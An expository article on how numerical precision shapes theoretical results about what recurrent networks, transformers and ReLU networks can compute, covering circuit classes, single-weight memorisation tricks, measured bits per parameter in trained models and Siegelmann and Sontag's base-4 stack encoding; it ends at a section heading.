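# Finite and Infinite Precision in Proofs About What Neural Networks Can Compute

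## Precision, neural networks and the machines they are compared with

A neural network's weights are the numbers set during training, its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input, and its precision is the number of bits available for each of these numbers. Theorists study what such networks can compute by comparing them with automata, Turing machines and Boolean circuits, and the outcome depends heavily on precision. A number with p bits can take 2ᵖ different values, but a real number has infinitely many digits, so a single one can hold a lookup table of any size. For example, if all yes-or-no questions of some kind are listed in a fixed order, their answers can be written as the binary digits of one number between 0 and 1, including answers that no algorithm can find. If a network has that number as a weight and can read its digits, its power comes from the weight,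 and a proof about it reveals little about the network's structure. A proof therefore has to state how many bits each number may have. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) note in their survey, *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, that different choices on this and similar points have led to seemingly contradictory results.

All of this concerns expressivity, the set of functions or languages that an architecture can compute for some choice of its weights. Whether training finds those weights is a separate question. A negative result on expressivity also limits training, since no procedure can find weights that do not exist, but we can infer much less about training from a positive result. In *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, Merrill (2021) thinks gradient descent is unlikely to find solutions that pack a large memory into the digits of one number, because a slight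 change in the weights ruins the encoding, which places these solutions in steep valleys of the loss that gradient descent tends to miss. Deep learning theory gives this intuition some support, but nobody has proved it in general.

Most of the theory treats a network as a recogniser of formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings, usually an infinite set, and each string is a finite sequence of symbols from a finite alphabet. PARITY, for example, is the set of strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s. A network recognises a language if it accepts exactly the strings in the language. For transformers, Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, require a linear function of one output vector, plus a constant, to be positive for exactly those strings. Their definition sets no minimum margin, so the gap between acceptance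 and rejection may shrink towards zero as strings get longer. This does no harm if the numbers are exact, but rounding can make the network misclassify strings.

The strings have no maximum length. If they had one, every language would be finite, many classes of languages would become the same class, and "precision that grows with the input" would be meaningless. Real models have a maximum, but Strobl and colleagues argue that it keeps rising and that some of the theoretical limits appear on short inputs. In one set of experiments, transformers failed to learn PARITY on strings of only 2 to 50 symbols.

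### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and keeps a vector of activations, its state. At step t it computes

hₜ = σ(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

where hₜ is the state, xₜ is a vector that stands for the current symbol, W and U are weight matrices, b is a weight vector, and σ is an activation function that acts on each entry separately. Many of the proofs use the saturated-linear function, which returns 0 below 0, x between 0 and 1, and 1 above 1. In ordinary use the network takes one step per symbol and then stops. Some constructions let it run on after the last symbol for as long as it needs, which gives it far more power.

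A single neuron's state can fill up quickly. Suppose the symbols are 0 and 1 and the update is hₜ = ½hₜ₋₁ + ½xₜ, starting from 0. On the input 1, 1, 0, the state goes from 0.1 to 0.11 to 0.011 in binary, which is the input in reverse order. After n symbols the neuron holds n bits, although its two weights need only one bit each. If the state can hold only three binary places, the oldest symbol is lost at the fourth step.

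A transformer takes in the whole string at once. It turns each symbol into a vector xᵢ, the sum of a vector for the symbol and a vector for its position i, and passes the n vectors through a fixed number of layers. In the form that Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, give, a layer works in four steps:

1. For every pair of positions i and j it computes a score sᵢⱼ = (Qxᵢ · Kxⱼ)/√d, where Q and K are weight matrices and d is the length of the vectors Qxᵢ.
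2. It turns the scores of position i into attention weights αᵢⱼ with the softmax function, which divides exp(sᵢⱼ) by the sum of exp(sᵢₖ) over all positions k. The n attention weights of a position are positive and add up to 1.
3. It forms the weighted sum of the vectors Vxⱼ, with V another weight matrix, multiplies the sum by an output matrix, and adds the result to xᵢ. Call the new vector yᵢ.
4. A small feedforward network computes W₂ max(0, W₁yᵢ + b₁) + b₂ at each position separately, and the layer adds this to yᵢ.

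Several attention heads, each with its own matrices, can carry out steps 1 to 3 in parallel. Practical models also rescale the vectors with layer normalization. Kolaitis and Sengupta leave this out of their equations but warn that it can change expressivity drastically.

Information passes between positions only in step 3, where many proofs replace softmax with something simpler. Hard attention puts all the weight on one position with the highest score, and saturated attention (or average-hard attention) divides it equally among all positions tied for the highest score. If m positions tie, each gets weight 1/m, so the computation includes a division, and the model's definition must specify how many bits of the quotient to keep. In a decoder, the kind of transformer that generates text, each position attends only to itself and to earlier ones. A decoder can also write tokens and read them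 back before it answers, which is called chain of thought.

### Number formats

In the simplest case, p bits represent the integers from 0 to 2ᵖ − 1. Fixed-point numbers are integers divided by a fixed power of two. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) uses b bits before the point, b bits after it, and a sign. For b = 2, these are the multiples of ¼ from −3.75 to 3.75. A result between two representable numbers is rounded to the nearest one, and a result outside the range becomes the nearest endpoint.

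In computer hardware, a floating-point number, or float, consists of a sign, a fixed number of significant bits and an exponent. Floats cover a much wider range than fixed-point numbers of the same length, but the gaps between them grow as the numbers do. With four significant bits, for example, the next number after 16 is 18. Theorists sometimes use the word differently. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith define a float as any fraction whose denominator is a power of two, with no limit on its length. They measure its size by the number of bits needed to write the sign, the numerator and the denominator, so ½ has size 5 (one bit for the sign and two each for the numerator and denominator).

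A rational number is a fraction with any whole-number denominator other than 0. Every rational has a finite description, but that description can grow under addition in a way that the description of these floats cannot. The sum of two fractions with denominators 8 and 32 has a denominator of at most 32, while ⅓ + ⅕ is 8/15, and adding a fraction with a new prime denominator multiplies the 15 by that prime. The real numbers also include numbers with no finite description.

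A network can use different precision in different places. Its weights are fixed before any input arrives, but its activations depend partly on the input and can need more bits. In the one-neuron example above, one-bit weights produce n-bit activations. The arithmetic in between may use a third precision. Svete and colleagues let a component, such as the attention step, use more bits than the activations, provided that it uses at most a constant factor more and rounds its output back to the activations' precision. These extra bits do not move the network into a different precision regime. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) begins with a more generous setting, in which "low precision" refers only to the activations, which are rounded, while the attention weights produced by the softmax keep full precision.

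It also matters when rounding happens. In the fixed-point numbers with b = 2, adding 3.75, 1 and −1 with rounding after every addition gives 2.75, because 3.75 + 1 overflows to 3.75 before 1 is subtracted. With rounding only at the end, the answer is 3.75. Strobl and colleagues list such choices among the details that can affect expressivity and that researchers have not yet formalised properly. Rounding can also help a construction because it is nonlinear. Svete and colleagues use it to compute nonlinear functions in parts of a transformer that would otherwise be linear.

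### Automata, counters and Turing machines

A finite automaton has a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next symbol, and a set of accepting states. Two states are enough for PARITY. The neural network model that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943 already resembled a finite automaton. Precision determines when the comparison holds, because a recurrent network of k neurons with p bits each has at most 2ᵏᵖ different states. If k and p stay fixed, the network is a finite automaton, whatever its weights.

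No finite automaton recognises the strings that consist of some number of a's followed by equally many b's, because it would have to store an unlimited count. A counter machine can recognise them. It is a finite automaton with a few integer counters that it can raise or lower by one, reset to zero, and test for zero. After n steps a counter lies between −n and n, so about log n bits are enough to store it (logarithms here are to base 2). Counters fail on balanced brackets of two kinds, because the machine has to store the order of the open brackets as well as their number. That takes a stack, a sequence of symbols that the machine can add to or remove from only at the top. Storing a stack can take a number of bits proportional to n.

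A Turing machine is a finite automaton with an unlimited tape. At each step it reads the cell under its head, writes a symbol there, moves one cell left or right, and changes state. Two stacks can replace the tape, one for the cells on each side of the head. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag used this form in 1992 to simulate a Turing machine with a recurrent network whose weights are rational. The class P contains the languages that a Turing machine can decide in a number of steps polynomial in the input length n.

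Some languages cannot be decided by any Turing machine. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given Turing machine eventually stops. In fact, most languages are undecidable. Each Turing machine has a finite description, so the machines can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the set of all languages is too large to number this way. The same argument applies to recurrent networks with rational weights, which also have finite descriptions. Merrill points out that a network with real weights has an infinite description, so the argument no longer applies.

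### Circuits, uniformity and advice

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops that takes n bits and returns one. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which corresponds to running time on an ideal parallel computer. Depth is a suitable measure for transformers because their number of layers does not grow with the input. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so recognizing a language requires a circuit family, one circuit for each input length.

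Nothing in this definition connects the circuit for length 10 with the circuit for length 11, so a circuit family can recognise a language that no algorithm decides. One example is the language that contains the string of n ones exactly when machine n halts, given some numbering of the Turing machines. This language is unary, meaning that it uses a single symbol, so there is only one candidate string at each length. If machine n halts, the circuit for length n is an AND gate over all the inputs. Otherwise, the circuit always returns 0. These circuits are all tiny, and together they recognise the language. The family exists, but nobody can write it down, because choosing the circuit for length n requires knowing whether machine n halts.

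A uniformity condition removes such cases by requiring one algorithm with limited resources to produce the circuit for every input length. A common version, L-uniformity, requires a Turing machine that takes n ones as input and writes out the circuit for length n using about log n bits of working memory. Some proofs about transformers use one set of weights for all input lengths, which Svete and colleagues call full uniformity. Others allow a different transformer for each length, and these transformers also need a uniformity condition, or they can recognise undecidable languages just as non-uniform circuits can.

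Non-uniformity can also be described in terms of advice. Along with its input, a machine receives an advice string that depends only on the input's length, even if no algorithm could compute the string from that length. P/poly is the class of languages that a Turing machine can decide in polynomial time with advice of polynomial length, and it is also the class of languages decided by circuit families of polynomial size. To simulate a circuit family, the machine takes a description of the circuit for each length as advice and evaluates it. To convert a machine with advice into circuits, one can unroll its steps into a circuit for each length and include the advice as constants. For the unary language above, one bit of advice per length is enough. A single real-valued weight can replace all the advice strings, because its infinitely many digits can encode them.

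Two smaller classes describe circuits of constant depth and polynomial size. AC0 allows NOT gates, and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. TC0 adds threshold gates, which return 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. The uniform versions of these classes and P/poly stand in the order

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ P ⊊ P/poly

where ⊊ marks an inclusion that mathematicians have proved to be strict. PARITY separates AC0 from TC0. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in the early 1980s that it lies outside AC0. With threshold gates it is easy: exactly k inputs are 1 if at least k are and at least k + 1 are not, so a circuit can test every odd k in parallel and combine the results with an OR gate. P/poly is strictly larger than P because it contains the undecidable unary language. The order holds only for uniform AC0 and TC0, since the non-uniform versions contain that language as well and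 so do not fit inside P.

Whether TC0 is smaller than P was an open problem when Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, but these proofs concern circuits that add and multiply and do not settle the question. This uncertainty affects how much a theorem about networks proves. If one kind of network stays within AC0 and another recognises PARITY, the second can do something the first cannot, with no further assumption. But to conclude that a network fails on some problem in P because it stays within uniform TC0, we must assume that the two classes differ, as most complexity theorists expect.

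### The precision regimes

A network's memory depends on how many numbers it stores as well as how many bits each one has. Svete and colleagues multiply the precision by the width, the number of entries in each position's vector, and call the product the volume. To give each of n positions its own label, a transformer needs a volume of at least about log n bits, which is about 20 bits for an input of a million symbols. Those bits can be spread over a few longer numbers or many short ones. The regimes below are measured in bits per number.

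| Regime | Bits per number on inputs of length n | Values one number can take | What fits into one number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | p, the same for every n | at most 2ᵖ | one item from a fixed list |
| Logarithmic | at most c log n, for a constant c | at most nᶜ | a position in the input, or a count up to n (for large enough c) |
| Polynomial | at most a polynomial in n | exponentially many in that polynomial | a copy of the whole input |
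| Unbounded rational | finite, with no limit set in advance | infinitely many, each with a finite description | any finite string, such as the contents of a tape |
| Real | infinitely many | more than any numbered list can contain | an infinite list, such as one answer for every input length |

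## How much information one parameter can hold in a feedforward network

A feedforward network passes its input through a fixed number of layers. It has no state that could accumulate digits over time, so any number with many digits must come from the weights or the input. The benefit of a high-precision weight depends on how many of its digits the layers can turn into different outputs. With some activation functions, a single weight can fit any set of data, but with commonly used ones, a network of fixed size can use only a limited number of digits.

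### One weight that fits any data

The classifier sign(sin(wx)) has one weight, w. It multiplies w by the input x and returns +1 or −1, the sign of the sine. It can label the n points x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = 0.01 and so on down to xₙ = 10⁻ⁿ in any way at all. To find the weight for a given labelling, add up 10ⁱ for every point xᵢ that should get −1, add 1, and multiply by π:

w = π (1 + Σ 10ⁱ), with the sum over all i whose label is −1.

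For a point xⱼ, the product wxⱼ is then π times a sum of powers of ten. Terms with i > j contribute even multiples of π, which leave the sine unchanged. The term with i = j is present only if xⱼ should get −1, and it adds π, which flips the sign. The remaining terms add up to between 0 and 0.112π, which is too little to change the sign again.

For two points, x₁ = 0.1 labelled −1 and x₂ = 0.01 labelled +1, the formula gives w = π(1 + 10) = 11π. The sine of wx₁ = 1.1π is about −0.31 and the sine of wx₂ = 0.11π is about 0.34, so the signs match both labels.

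A family of classifiers shatters a set of n points if it can label them in all 2ⁿ ways. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters, and learning theorists use it to estimate how many examples a learner needs. Since n was arbitrary above, the family sign(sin(wx)) has infinite VC dimension, although it has only one parameter.

This depends on unlimited precision. Rounding w to the nearest whole number doesn't change any label (in the example, 35 works as well as 11π), but that whole number still has about 3.3 bits per point. Any choice of points requires at least one bit per point, because a weight with p bits gives at most 2ᵖ classifiers, which can shatter at most p points.

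Steven Piantadosi published a similar trick for numerical data in 2018, and Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, worked it out in detail. The curve

f(k) = sin²(2^(kτ) · arcsin √α)

has one parameter, α, and for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on it returns the values of any chosen data set, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The constant τ is the number of bits kept for each value.

Each value is written with τ binary digits, and these are joined in order into one binary fraction a. Doubling a and dropping the whole part moves the digits one place to the left, so doing this kτ times puts value k first after the binary point, counting the values from zero. For example, with τ = 2, the values 0.75 and 0.25 are 0.11 and 0.01 in binary, so a is 0.1101. Two doublings leave 0.01, which is 0.25.

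Dropping the whole part makes the function jump, so Boué uses the logistic map, which replaces z by 4z(1 − z), to get a smooth curve. If z = sin²(2πa), then 4z(1 − z) = sin²(4πa), so each step of the map doubles a, and the whole part has no effect because the sine is periodic. Boué therefore converts each value x to arcsin(√x)/(2π), joins the digits of the results to form a, and sets α = sin²(2πa). The curve is then within π/2^(τ−1) of each value, or about 0.025 for τ = 8.

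At 8 bits per value, 50 values need an α with 400 bits, or about 120 decimal digits, and 1,000 values need about 2,400 digits. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 values and would need 24,576 bits. A standard double-precision float has 53 significant bits, enough for six values, so Boué had to use software for arbitrarily long numbers. The parameter is as long as the data, so the curve doesn't compress the data. It also doesn't generalise. Boué encoded 95 daily values of the S&P 500 share index in about 760 bits, and from day 96 on the curve returned random values. Boué concludes that the number of parameters is a poor measure of a model's complexity, and that measures based on description length may be better.

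Hardly anyone uses a sine as an activation function, but a function that only ever rises can cause the same problem. Maass (1997) reports in *Bounds for the Computational Power and Learning Complexity of Analog Neural Nets* that Eduardo Sontag constructed a monotone function, as smooth as one likes, with which networks of two units can compute every Boolean function of n inputs if their weights are large enough.

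It is easy to hide a wave in a rising curve. The function

Θ(x) = ½ + arctan(x)/π + cos(x)/(7(1 + x²))

rises from 0 to 1 without ever turning back, because the ripple from the cosine is too shallow to reverse the slope. Give one unit the input x and another the input −x, add their outputs and subtract 1. The arctangents cancel and 2cos(x)/(7(1 + x²)) is left, which has the sign of the cosine. With wx − π/2 in place of x, these two units do the same as sign(sin(wx)).

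For Boolean functions, we can replace the ripple with small smooth bumps at the positive whole numbers. An upward bump stands for 1 and a downward bump for 0, and together the bumps encode the truth tables of all Boolean functions, one after another. The weights 1, 2, 4 and so on turn the n input bits into a whole number, and the bias adds the position where the right table starts. There are 2^(2ⁿ) tables for n inputs, so the bias needs at least about 2ⁿ bits to pick one out, about as many as the table has entries.

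### Where real weights add little

A weighted threshold gate returns 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. Suppose it has three Boolean inputs and tests whether √2·x₁ + √3·x₂ + π·x₃ ≥ 3.1. The weights have infinitely many digits, but the test x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ ≥ 2 gives the same answer on all eight input combinations.

Every threshold gate with m Boolean inputs can be computed with weights of O(m log m) bits. The gate has 2ᵐ possible inputs, and each puts one linear inequality on the weights and the threshold. If a system of linear inequalities with small integer coefficients has a real solution, then by Cramer's rule it also has one in which every unknown is a quotient of two determinants built from the coefficients. These determinants have about m rows, so their size is at most roughly m!, which takes O(m log m) bits to write. Maass credits this bound to Saburo Muroga, and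 the proof that some gates need weights of that length to Johan Håstad. It follows that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size compute the same functions, those in non-uniform TC0, whether their weights are arbitrary reals or only −1, 0 and 1.

Networks with the saturated-linear function are harder to analyse, because the values that pass between their gates can have any number of digits too. Before Maass's work, nobody could prove that there was even one Boolean function that such networks could not compute with constant depth and polynomial size, as Maass recounts in *Computing on Analog Neural Nets with Arbitrary Real Weights*.

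Maass proved that rational weights with polynomially many bits are enough for these networks when the inputs are Boolean. The theorem covers any piecewise-linear activation function whose breakpoints and coefficients can be written with few bits. If the network has w parameters and the activation functions' constants have a bits before and after the binary point, the numerators and common denominator of the rational weights need only O(wa + w log w) bits.

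The determinant argument does not apply directly. If one gate multiplies its input by α and the next multiplies the result by β, the conditions on the weights contain the product αβ and are no longer linear. Maass removes the products as follows:

1. Copy every gate that feeds several others, until each gate feeds only one. At constant depth the network stays polynomial in size.
2. Starting from the output, move the size of each weight back through the gate before it. Multiplying the output of a saturated-linear gate by c > 0 has the same effect as multiplying its input by c and letting it saturate at c instead of 1. Afterwards all weights between gates are −1, 0 or 1. The unknowns are the weights on the inputs, the biases, the output threshold and one scale c for each gate, and none of them multiplies another.
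3. For every possible input, write down inequalities that state which linear piece each gate is using. Scale all unknowns up until every strict inequality holds by at least 1. The system is linear, and the original real weights, after the changes in step 2, solve it.
4. Use the determinant argument to get a short rational solution, and undo step 2 by dividing the scales out again.

The system can contain exponentially many inequalities, since every input contributes some, but the size of the solution depends only on the number of unknowns. Threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can do the network's arithmetic with weights this short, so the network stays within non-uniform TC0 even with real weights. Maass extends this conclusion to piecewise-polynomial activation functions with a different argument that treats products of weights as extra unknowns.

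The theorem gives no bound for the logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ). Maass, Schnitger and Sontag had covered that function in *On the Computational Power of Sigmoid versus Boolean Threshold Circuits*, under the further assumptions that the weights are at most polynomially large and that the output stays at least 1/p(n) away from the decision threshold, for some polynomial p. Every gate can then be off by a polynomially small amount without changing the answer, so O(log n) bits per number are enough. The assumptions were made because of Sontag's two-unit networks, which need very large weights.

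Graded outputs add some computing power even without high-precision weights. Maass and colleagues gave a two-layer circuit of five sigmoid gates, with short rational weights, that decides whether exactly one of two n-bit strings has a majority of 1s. They proved that no two-layer circuit with a fixed number of threshold gates can do this for all n.

The results above are for Boolean inputs. For real inputs, the VC dimension measures how much a network can store. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) gives bounds for networks with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns max(0, x). With W real-valued weights and L layers, the VC dimension is at most C·WL log W for a constant C, and some networks reach c·WL log(W/L) for a smaller constant c. The table compares these bounds with those for other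 activation functions, where U is the number of units.

| Activation function | VC dimension with real weights |
|---|---|
| Piecewise constant, such as a threshold | at most of order W log W |
| Piecewise linear, such as ReLU | at most of order WL log W |
| Piecewise polynomial of bounded degree | at most of order WL² + WL log W, and at most of order WU |
| Sine | infinite, even for W = 1 |

The activation function matters because it affects how often the output can go up and down. The k-th binary digit of a number between 0 and 1 switches about 2ᵏ times as the number increases from 0 to 1, so a network that computes this digit must oscillate that often. A single sine unit can oscillate any number of times if its weight is large enough, but a ReLU network of fixed size has a limited number of linear pieces and so can oscillate only a limited number of times. Bartlett and colleagues prove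 that if such a ReLU network can tell odd from even for all whole numbers below 2ᵐ, then m is at most of order L log(W/L).

A smooth, monotone activation function does not guarantee that a network has finite VC dimension. Sontag's function and the logistic sigmoid are both smooth and monotone, but a fixed-size network using Sontag's function can have infinite VC dimension, while Marek Karpinski and Angus Macintyre proved in the 1990s that the VC dimension of sigmoid networks is at most polynomial in the number of weights.

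Depth matters because each additional layer lets a ReLU network extract a few more digits of a weight. Running a recurrent network for more steps is like adding layers. If the number of steps is unlimited, the saturated-linear function is enough to extract as many digits of a real weight as needed, so one weight can encode a whole circuit family.

### Reading bits with ReLU layers

A ReLU network can read the digits of a long weight one after another, a technique known as bit extraction. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, do it with the triangle function

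φ(z) = max(0, max(0, 2z) − max(0, 4z − 2)),

which rises from 0 to 1 as z goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as z goes from ½ to 1. Applying φ twice gives two triangles, three times gives four, and i times gives 2ⁱ⁻¹. The i-th binary digit of z is 1 exactly where the i-fold function is falling. To find out whether it is falling, the network evaluates it at two neighbouring points and compares the results.

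For example, let the stored number be binary 10, written as the binary fraction 0.10, which equals 0.5 in decimal. The network uses two points slightly above 0.5, namely 0.5625 and 0.625. Applying φ once gives 0.875 and 0.75. The second value is lower than the first, so the first digit is 1. Applying φ again gives 0.25 and 0.5. The second value is now higher, so the second digit is 0. Reading each digit takes a few layers of constant width, and the same layers work for any stored number.

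With this tool Vardi and colleagues build a network that memorises N labelled points, which means that it returns the right label for each. It works in three stages:

1. Two layers project the points onto a line, scaled so that any two of them end up at least 2 apart.
2. The construction divides the line into about √(N log N) intervals with about √(N/log N) points each. Two long whole numbers go with each interval. One contains the rounded positions of all its points, written one after another, and the other contains their labels in the same order. The network finds the interval of its input and passes on the two numbers.
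3. The network extracts the positions one by one and compares each with the input. At the match, it outputs the label from the corresponding place in the other number.

A million points are divided into about 4,500 intervals of about 220 points each. If each position takes 40 bits, the number that stores an interval's positions has roughly 9,000 bits. The whole network is 12 units wide and has √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors. The points must not lie too close together, because Sontag had shown that ReLU networks need a number of parameters proportional to N to memorise arbitrary sets of N points.

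A counting argument shows that the long weights are unavoidable. Writing down W parameters with B bits each, and which units they connect, takes O(WB + W log W) bits. There are therefore at most 2^O(WB + W log W) different networks, so their VC dimension is O(WB + W log W). To memorise N points with N^(1−ε) parameters, where ε is between 0 and ½, a network needs about N^ε bits per weight. Vardi and colleagues also prove the converse, that about N/B parameters are enough with B bits per weight, for any B up to √N. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of parameters times the bits per parameter is N, so longer weights reduce the number of parameters needed but not the total number of bits.

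Increasing precision beyond √N bits per parameter does not further reduce the number of parameters needed. A ReLU network with W parameters has VC dimension at most of order W², even with real weights, so it needs at least about √N parameters at any precision.

The lower bound of Bartlett and colleagues also relies on bit extraction. They store m labels in the binary digits of each of n weights and so shatter mn points. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) studies networks that must give the right label throughout a small region around each data point. Its construction with about √N parameters also needs long weights, with about √N bits each.

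### Measurements of trained language models

The weights in these constructions are set by hand. To find out how much information a weight holds after training, researchers train a model on data whose information content they know exactly and measure how much of that information the model has kept.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes from scratch on English sentences about invented people. Each person has a random name and six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. The attributes hold about 47 bits of information per person, and the name adds some more. The researchers used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Models of the GPT-2 type, whatever their depth and width, stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and 1 bit per parameter after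 100.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models in 16-bit precision and then rounded the finished weights. Rounding to 8-bit integers did not reduce the models' capacity, but rounding to 4-bit integers reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter, although a 4-bit weight could in principle hold 4 bits.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation using data with no general patterns for a model to learn. Each sequence consisted of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that has memorised a sequence assigns it a high probability, so the sequence can be encoded in fewer bits. The researchers counted the bits saved over the whole data set. As they enlarged the data set, this total rose and then levelled off, and they took the maximum as the model's capacity.

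Morris and colleagues did this for GPT-2 style models with one to eight layers and between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, and found that they stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, the amount of information in 36,000 of the random sequences. Because training may not find the parameter values that store the most, they regard their figures as lower bounds on what the architecture could store.

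They also compared number formats during training. Their models averaged 3.51 bits per parameter in bfloat16, a 16-bit float, and 3.83 in 32-bit floats, so doubling the length of every weight added 9% to the capacity. In the construction of Vardi and colleagues, doubling the length of the weights would roughly halve the number of parameters needed. The trained models evidently make little use of the extra digits, which fits Merrill's expectation that gradient descent tends to miss densely packed solutions.

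The difference between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter probably has more than one cause. The two studies used different data and counted bits differently, and Morris and colleagues trained for much longer. In their training, a data set just large enough to fill the 6.86-million-parameter model would have been repeated more than 50,000 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits and uses factual knowledge to estimate the size of models whose developers do not disclose it.

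Later measurements suggest that the capacity of transformers per parameter can fall outside even this range. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to a task with random labels, using six model widths and two training runs for each setting. Capacity still grew in proportion to the number of parameters, but the fitted rate was 0.78 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of the earlier rate. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) measures the smallest vector length at which a transformer memorises N items perfectly, instead of fitting a single rate, and finds that this length grows with log N over the range tested.

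Several papers from 2026 study weights stored in fewer bits. *Bits and Memories* (2026) measured how much training text three models could still reproduce word for word after their weights were rounded. At 8 bits they lost almost nothing. At 4 bits a 410-million-parameter model lost nearly three quarters of the memorised text but a little under half of its general capability, measured by how well it predicts text. The strongest of the three models kept 91% of its capability and 55% of its memorised text in a 4-bit floating-point format. Exact recall seems to depend more on the finer digits of the weights than general capability does.

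A model trained in the short format from the start may adapt to it. *Linger and Lose* (2026) repeated the biography experiment with 4-bit weights and with ternary weights, which take only three values. A ternary weight can hold at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, while the data contained 2.25 bits per parameter. The input and output layers stayed at 4 bits. Some of the low-bit runs collapsed, and their measured capacity fluctuated between low and partial levels from one evaluation to the next. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) found that models trained with 4-bit floats learn rare facts more slowly. That experiment measured how many exposures a fact needs, so it doesn't show how much such a model could eventually store.

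A model with a fixed memory budget can have many weights with few bits each or fewer weights with more bits each. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) trained models at several precisions and fitted a formula for how the loss depends on the number of weights and the bits in each. Each bit reduced the loss less as the number of bits per weight grew, so for a fixed budget the formula predicts a lower loss with more weights and fewer bits in each. This differs from the theory of ReLU networks, in which the total number of bits limits what a network can memorise and their division among the weights makes little difference up to √N bits per weight.

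## Storing a Turing machine's memory in one neuron of a recurrent network

Unlike a feedforward network, a recurrent network can build up numbers with many digits as it runs, even if its weights have only a few. In *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1991) used this to prove that a network with a fixed number of neurons and rational weights can simulate any Turing machine. Jordan Pollack had already designed a universal recurrent network in 1987, but it multiplied activations together and used some neurons with sharp thresholds. Pollack conjectured that the multiplication was necessary. In Siegelmann and Sontag's network, each neuron only adds up weighted inputs and applies the saturated-linear function, written σ below, which cuts values off at 0 and 1.

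The first version of the construction used three counters. A count of 3 is stored as the binary fraction 0.111. The network adds one to a count stored as q by computing ½q + ½, and subtracts one by computing 2q − 1. Three counters are enough to simulate a Turing machine, but a tape with k bits becomes a count of up to about 2ᵏ, so the network can take exponentially longer than the machine.

### A stack as a fraction in base 4

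A year later, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, removed the exponential slowdown by storing the symbols themselves. They replaced the tape with two stacks and represented each stack by one number. If a stack contains the bits a₁, a₂, …, aₖ from the top down, its number is

q = (2a₁ + 1)/4 + (2a₂ + 1)/4² + … + (2aₖ + 1)/4ᵏ.

In base 4, a 0 on the stack becomes the digit 1 and a 1 becomes the digit 3. An empty stack is q = 0. The network needs four operations:

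| Operation | Formula |
|---|---|
| Read the top bit | top = σ(4q − 2) |
| Test whether the stack is non-empty | σ(4q) |
| Push a bit a | q/4 + (2a + 1)/4 |
| Pop | 4q − 2·top − 1 |

Multiplying q by 4 moves its digits one place to the left, so 4q is the first digit plus a remainder smaller than 1. The network reads the top bit by computing σ(4q − 2). If the top bit is 1, the first digit is 3, so 4q − 2 is at least 1 and σ returns 1; if the top bit is 0, the first digit is 1, so 4q − 2 is negative and σ returns 0. For any non-empty stack, 4q is at least 1, so σ(4q) is 1. To pop, the network subtracts the first digit, 2·top + 1, from 4q. To push, it divides q by 4, which moves the digits one place to the right, and puts the new digit in the first place.

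Here is the stack 1, 0, 1 after one push and two pops:

| Step | Stack, top first | q | q in base 4 | Top bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0, 1 | 0.859375 | 0.313 | σ(1.4375) = 1 |
| Push 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.46484375 | 0.1313 | σ(−0.140625) = 0 |
| Pop | 1, 0, 1 | 0.859375 | 0.313 | σ(1.4375) = 1 |
| Pop | 0, 1 | 0.4375 | 0.13 | σ(−0.25) = 0 |

Ordinary binary digits would take only one bit per symbol, but the network could not read them reliably. A stack with a single 1 is 0.1, or ½, and a stack with a 0 on top of twenty 1s is less than a millionth below ½. To read the top bit, a neuron's output would have to jump from 0 to 1 across that difference, and each further 1 at the bottom of the stack halves the difference. No continuous function can do this for stacks of every height. A neuron with a sharp threshold could, but Siegelmann (1993), in *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks*,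 considers it unreasonable to assume that a physical device can separate two values however close they are. Binary digits also give an empty stack and a stack of 0s the same number, 0.

With the digits 1 and 3 in base 4, an empty stack has the value 0, a stack with a 0 on top lies between ¼ and ½, and a stack with a 1 on top lies between ¾ and 1. The function σ(4q − 2) rises from 0 to 1 between ½ and ¾, and σ(4q) does so between 0 and ¼. No stack has a value inside either gap. The same pattern of gaps repeats at every later digit, as in the Cantor set, so this is known as a Cantor-set encoding.

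### A finite control that only adds

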